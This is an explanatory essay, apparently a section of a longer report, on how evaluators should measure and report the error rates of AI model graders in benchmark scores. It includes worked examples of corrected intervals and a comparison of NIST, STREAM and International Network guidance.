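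Providers also withdraw models. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the possible withdrawal of the grader model as a significant operational risk and recommends that evaluators have a documented procedure for replacing it. If the evaluator has kept the old responses and their human labels, it can measure the new grader's error rates on them without further labelling.

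*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping full logs of both the grader and the tested model, along with the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings. Publishing the mark for each question lets readers recompute the interval, group related questions or check whether a few questions produced most of a lead. If the report also includes the human labels, readers can calculate the grader's error rates.

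The report should also state whether the grader wrote any of the responses, comes from the same developer as a tested model, or helped to train one. These relationships can make error rates unequal, but their effect is hard to predict. Qwen 2.5 32B favoured its own inferior responses in the study described earlier, while Gemma 4 rejected a quarter of the correct biology answers from an older Gemma model. Readers who know about such a relationship know where to look for unequal error rates, but they need labels to check whether the rates actually differ.

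### Who made the reference labels and how often the grader matched them

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows why readers need a definition of a correct label. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals, with each scientist covering papers in their own subfield. They judged first whether a criticism was correct, then, if so, whether it was significant, and finally, if it was at least marginally significant, whether it had enough evidence behind it.

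The result depends on which of these judgments counts as a pass. On a measure combining all three, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. Readers would miss this if a report gave only the share of "good" criticisms. Because Kim and colleagues describe the raters, the criteria and the order of the judgments, readers can choose the measure that suits their purpose.

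Kim and colleagues also released a benchmark that applies the experts' criteria automatically. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 score of 48.5% on it, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 50.5%. F1 combines the share of a system's outputs that are right with the share of all the right ones that it finds. The experts had rated criticisms from humans and three earlier models. Error rates measured on those ratings would apply to the newer models only if the automatic grading worked equally well on the newer models' criticisms, so a two-point lead needs separate evidence.

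The report should also state how the evaluator chose which responses to label, because some corrections need a random sample of the tested responses. It should state whether more than one person labelled each response, how often the labellers agreed and how they settled disagreements.

Errors in an answer key can distort other measures too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes AI agents that solved customer-service tasks with justified confidence but appeared overconfident because the benchmark marked their solutions wrong. The agents' confidence matched their results better on verified tasks alone in almost every case.

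The sensitivity and specificity need intervals because small calibration sets give imprecise estimates. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Mistral Large had an estimated J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's responses, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the grader's marks might have carried no information about which of Gemma 3's answers were correct. On Qwen's responses, its J was 0.38, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.49, so an average over both models would have concealed the grader's weak performance on Gemma 3.

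A report that compares models should give q1 and q0 separately for each model, with the number of labels used to estimate each. The difference in J is not enough, because J can be the same for two models even when the grader is more lenient toward one of them.

### What current guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, it lists two sources of variation that add together, the tested model's varying responses and the choice of test items, neither of which is grader error. The comment also quotes the draft's warning that prompt format and task conditions can cause systematic variation that the statistical analysis may not cover. The analysis may miss a grader's systematic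 errors for the same reason.

The International Network goes further on graders. It recommends checking a grader for bias and comparing its marks with human judgments on a representative sample, and it suggests considering several graders and prediction-powered inference. On uncertainty, it recommends only that evaluators report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart). The document doesn't explain how the results of the human check should affect those intervals, and it leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope. An evaluator could therefore find a ten-point bias, publish it in an appendix and still print the unadjusted interval of 57% to 63% beside the score.

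The International Network advises evaluators to use the same rubric and grader for all models, so that comparisons reflect the responses and not differences in judging. Using the same grader is sensible, but it does not remove those differences, as Fiedler's biology results showed.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a community standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its summary checklist has three questions about model graders: which model did the grading and how was it modified, how did the grading work, and did anyone compare the grader with humans or other graders? Another covers uncertainty and the number of runs.

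The table compares STREAM's summary checklist with Fiedler's list and the International Network's guidance. A dash marks an item that the list or guidance does not explicitly include.

| Item | Fiedler | STREAM checklist | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the score | Intervals, with the randomness they cover | Uncertainty measure and number of runs | Standard errors or intervals |
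| Grader model and process | – | Yes | Yes, with logs |
| Comparison with human labels | Calibration design and size | Whether anyone compared the grader with humans or other graders | Check on a representative sample |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Yes, with intervals | – | – |
| Difference between compared models | Difference in J, with an interval | – | – |
| Relation of grader to tested model | – | – | – |

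The three sets of guidance have different purposes. STREAM covers whole safety evaluations, of which grading is a small part, and the International Network's document is an introduction for outside evaluators. But an evaluator could follow either one's grading advice and still leave readers unable to correct the score. If evaluators state only that "the grader was compared with human experts," readers can't tell how often it accepted wrong answers. Even with a reported agreement rate of 80%, the score could still be biased by ten points, as the running example shows.

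### What published reports disclose

Developers' safety reports have been uneven even on basic items. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two analysts assessed the report independently before all three agreed on a result. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

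Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. No single evaluation met as many. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. On a virology test that all three companies used, only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two included.

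The virology test also shows how much the scoring method can matter even without a model grader. When the models had to choose a single answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at the task. When the test's developer later required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

All three reports predate STREAM, so they show what developers chose to disclose without it. Reed and colleagues selected them for their relatively detailed documentation, and some other companies had published no report for their leading model. Disclosure may have improved since.

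Several 2026 benchmark papers publish useful figures about their graders, but the figures measure different things. The business benchmark described earlier reports its grader's average leniency, which readers can subtract from a score if the tested model resembles the ones that humans graded. *Rubricon* reports the agreement between repeated runs, which measures noise but not bias. Hisada and colleagues report the agreement between two physicians, which indicates how uncertain the reference labels are, and separately report re-grading noise. To correct a pass rate for a different model, readers need q1 and q0, which can't be calculated from any of these figures alone.

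### Three ways to word the same score

In the running example, the grader passed 600 of 1,000 responses to medical questions. Many reports would present the result like this:

> The model answers 60% of medical questions correctly (95% interval 57% to 63%).

The interval is for the grader's pass rate, so the hospital in the earlier example, which requires 55%, could wrongly conclude that the model qualifies.

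An evaluator without human labels can correct the wording at no cost:

> The grader passed 60% of the model's responses to 1,000 medical questions (95% interval 57% to 63%). The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Nobody has compared this grader with physicians on these questions, so the share of correct responses could lie well outside the interval.

This version is accurate but doesn't help the hospital much, because it contains no estimate of the grader's error. The evaluator could add the bounds from the previous section, 36% to 62%, and state where the assumed error rates come from.

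Now suppose that physicians have labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses that the same model gave to an earlier set of questions. The evaluator can then show the two sources of uncertainty separately:

> The model answers an estimated 50% of medical questions correctly (95% interval 40% to 60%). The choice of 1,000 questions contributes ±5 points to this interval, and uncertainty about the grader's error rates contributes ±9. The estimate corrects the grader's raw pass rate of 60%. On earlier questions, the grader passed 90 of 100 correct responses (interval 83% to 95%) and failed 70 of 100 incorrect ones (60% to 78%). The correction assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the new questions, which has not been tested.

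The choice of questions now contributes five points instead of three because the correction divides the raw score's error by J. The evaluator combines the two parts by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about ten points. This is less than their sum of fourteen because independent errors partly offset each other.

The hospital can see from this version that the evidence doesn't settle whether the model reaches 55%, and that extra labels would help more than extra questions. It can also see from the last sentence which assumption to check first, because the whole interval would be invalid if the grader did worse on the new questions.

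### Wording for a comparison

A claim that one model is better than another needs a different warning, because a large bias does not matter for the ranking if the error rates are equal. In the earlier example, the grader passed 60% of model A's responses and 54% of model B's. A report without human labels could use this wording:

> On the same 1,000 questions, the grader passed 6 percentage points more of model A's responses than of model B's (paired 95% confidence interval 2 to 10). The interval does not account for differences in how accurately the grader marks the two models' responses, and such a difference could explain the lead.

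If good evidence shows that the grader's error rates are equal for both models, the evaluator can claim that A is more accurate. The evaluator still needs to correct the size of the lead, because the grader's errors shrink the true ten-point gap to six points.

Good evidence that a grader's error rates are equal for two models requires many labels. Suppose physicians label 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses from each model, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct responses and 30% of the incorrect ones for both. With so few labels, the true rates could still differ between the models. If the models' average true pass rate is 45%, uncertainty in the four estimated rates translates to about ±8 points of uncertainty in the graded gap, which is more than the gap itself. After adding the uncertainty from the choice of questions, the part of the gap that reflects a real difference in accuracy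 could be anywhere from −3 to +15 points.

The same 400 labels are more useful if the physicians mark both models' responses to 200 randomly chosen questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' true results, the physicians' labels alone would typically show a lead of 10 points for A, with an interval from 3 to 17. The report could then state:

> Physicians marked both models' responses to 200 randomly chosen questions, and model A's pass rate was 10 percentage points higher (paired 95% interval 3 to 17). Across all 1,000 questions, the automated grader also scored model A higher, by 6 points (2 to 10).

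The physicians' labels support this claim on their own, so it does not depend on equal error rates. The evaluator could narrow the interval by combining the labels with the grader's marks. Either way, the report should give the labelled result first, because readers could otherwise mistake the grader's narrower interval for stronger evidence.

### Cost, confidentiality and the choice of one interval or two

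Evaluators use model graders partly because human labelling is expensive. The scientists in the study of AI reviewers spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, about nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, 200 labels would take about 32 hours, and a benchmark with 30 models would need nearly a thousand hours for 200 labels per model. Few evaluators outside large companies could afford that for every release.

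A smaller sample can still reveal a large bias. In the running example, 100 random labels, or about 16 hours of work at the same rate, would typically give an estimated grader bias of 10 points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 18.5. That estimate is too imprecise to correct the score well, but it is enough to show that the raw score is probably too high. For a large leaderboard, the evaluator could focus the labeling on models whose order matters to a decision and report only graded pass rates for the others. An evaluator who can't collect any labels can still name the grader, publish the prompt and use the more cautious wording.

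Confidentiality is a stronger reason for withholding test content. A published question about biological weapons could help someone misuse the information, and models may learn any published test. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, recently built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with the NIST centre responsible for the AI 800-2 draft. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues for keeping the data private because models overfit to widely distributed tests.

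Evaluators can disclose most details about grading without publishing any questions. The grader's name, the number of labels, the labellers' qualifications and the two error rates reveal almost nothing about the test's content. The grading prompt may be sensitive if it contains answers or a detailed rubric, but the evaluator can publish the general instructions and withhold the rest. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that must stay secret to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report. The statement would be more useful if it confirmed that the body had checked the grader's error rates against the labels, rather than only that it had seen the test.

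A report can reasonably combine the interval for test items and the interval for grader error when both come from random samples, as in the third version above. A single interval is easier to use, and readers who see two may notice only the smaller one. The report should still give the separate parts, because the evaluator can use them to decide whether to spend more on questions or on labels.

When the range for grader error is a judgment, the evaluator should report it separately from the confidence interval. Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN who now studies AI behaviour, describes how an experimenter can look for systematic error by varying conditions that should not affect the result. If the result changes, the experimenter adds the change as a separate uncertainty. He calls this method an art with no universal formula. An evaluator who tries three grading prompts and gets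 scores of 56%, 60% and 63% can report that range, but its coverage is unknown. Including it in a 95% interval would imply more precision than the evidence supports. The range would also omit any error that all three prompts share.

Evaluators also have a competitive reason not to disclose grader error. In the running example, the corrected score is ten points lower, and its interval is more than three times as wide, so a developer who reports that interval may look less careful than a rival who doesn't. A developer has little to gain from disclosing this alone, which is an argument for including q1 and q0 in a common standard such as STREAM, where readers could see if they were missing.
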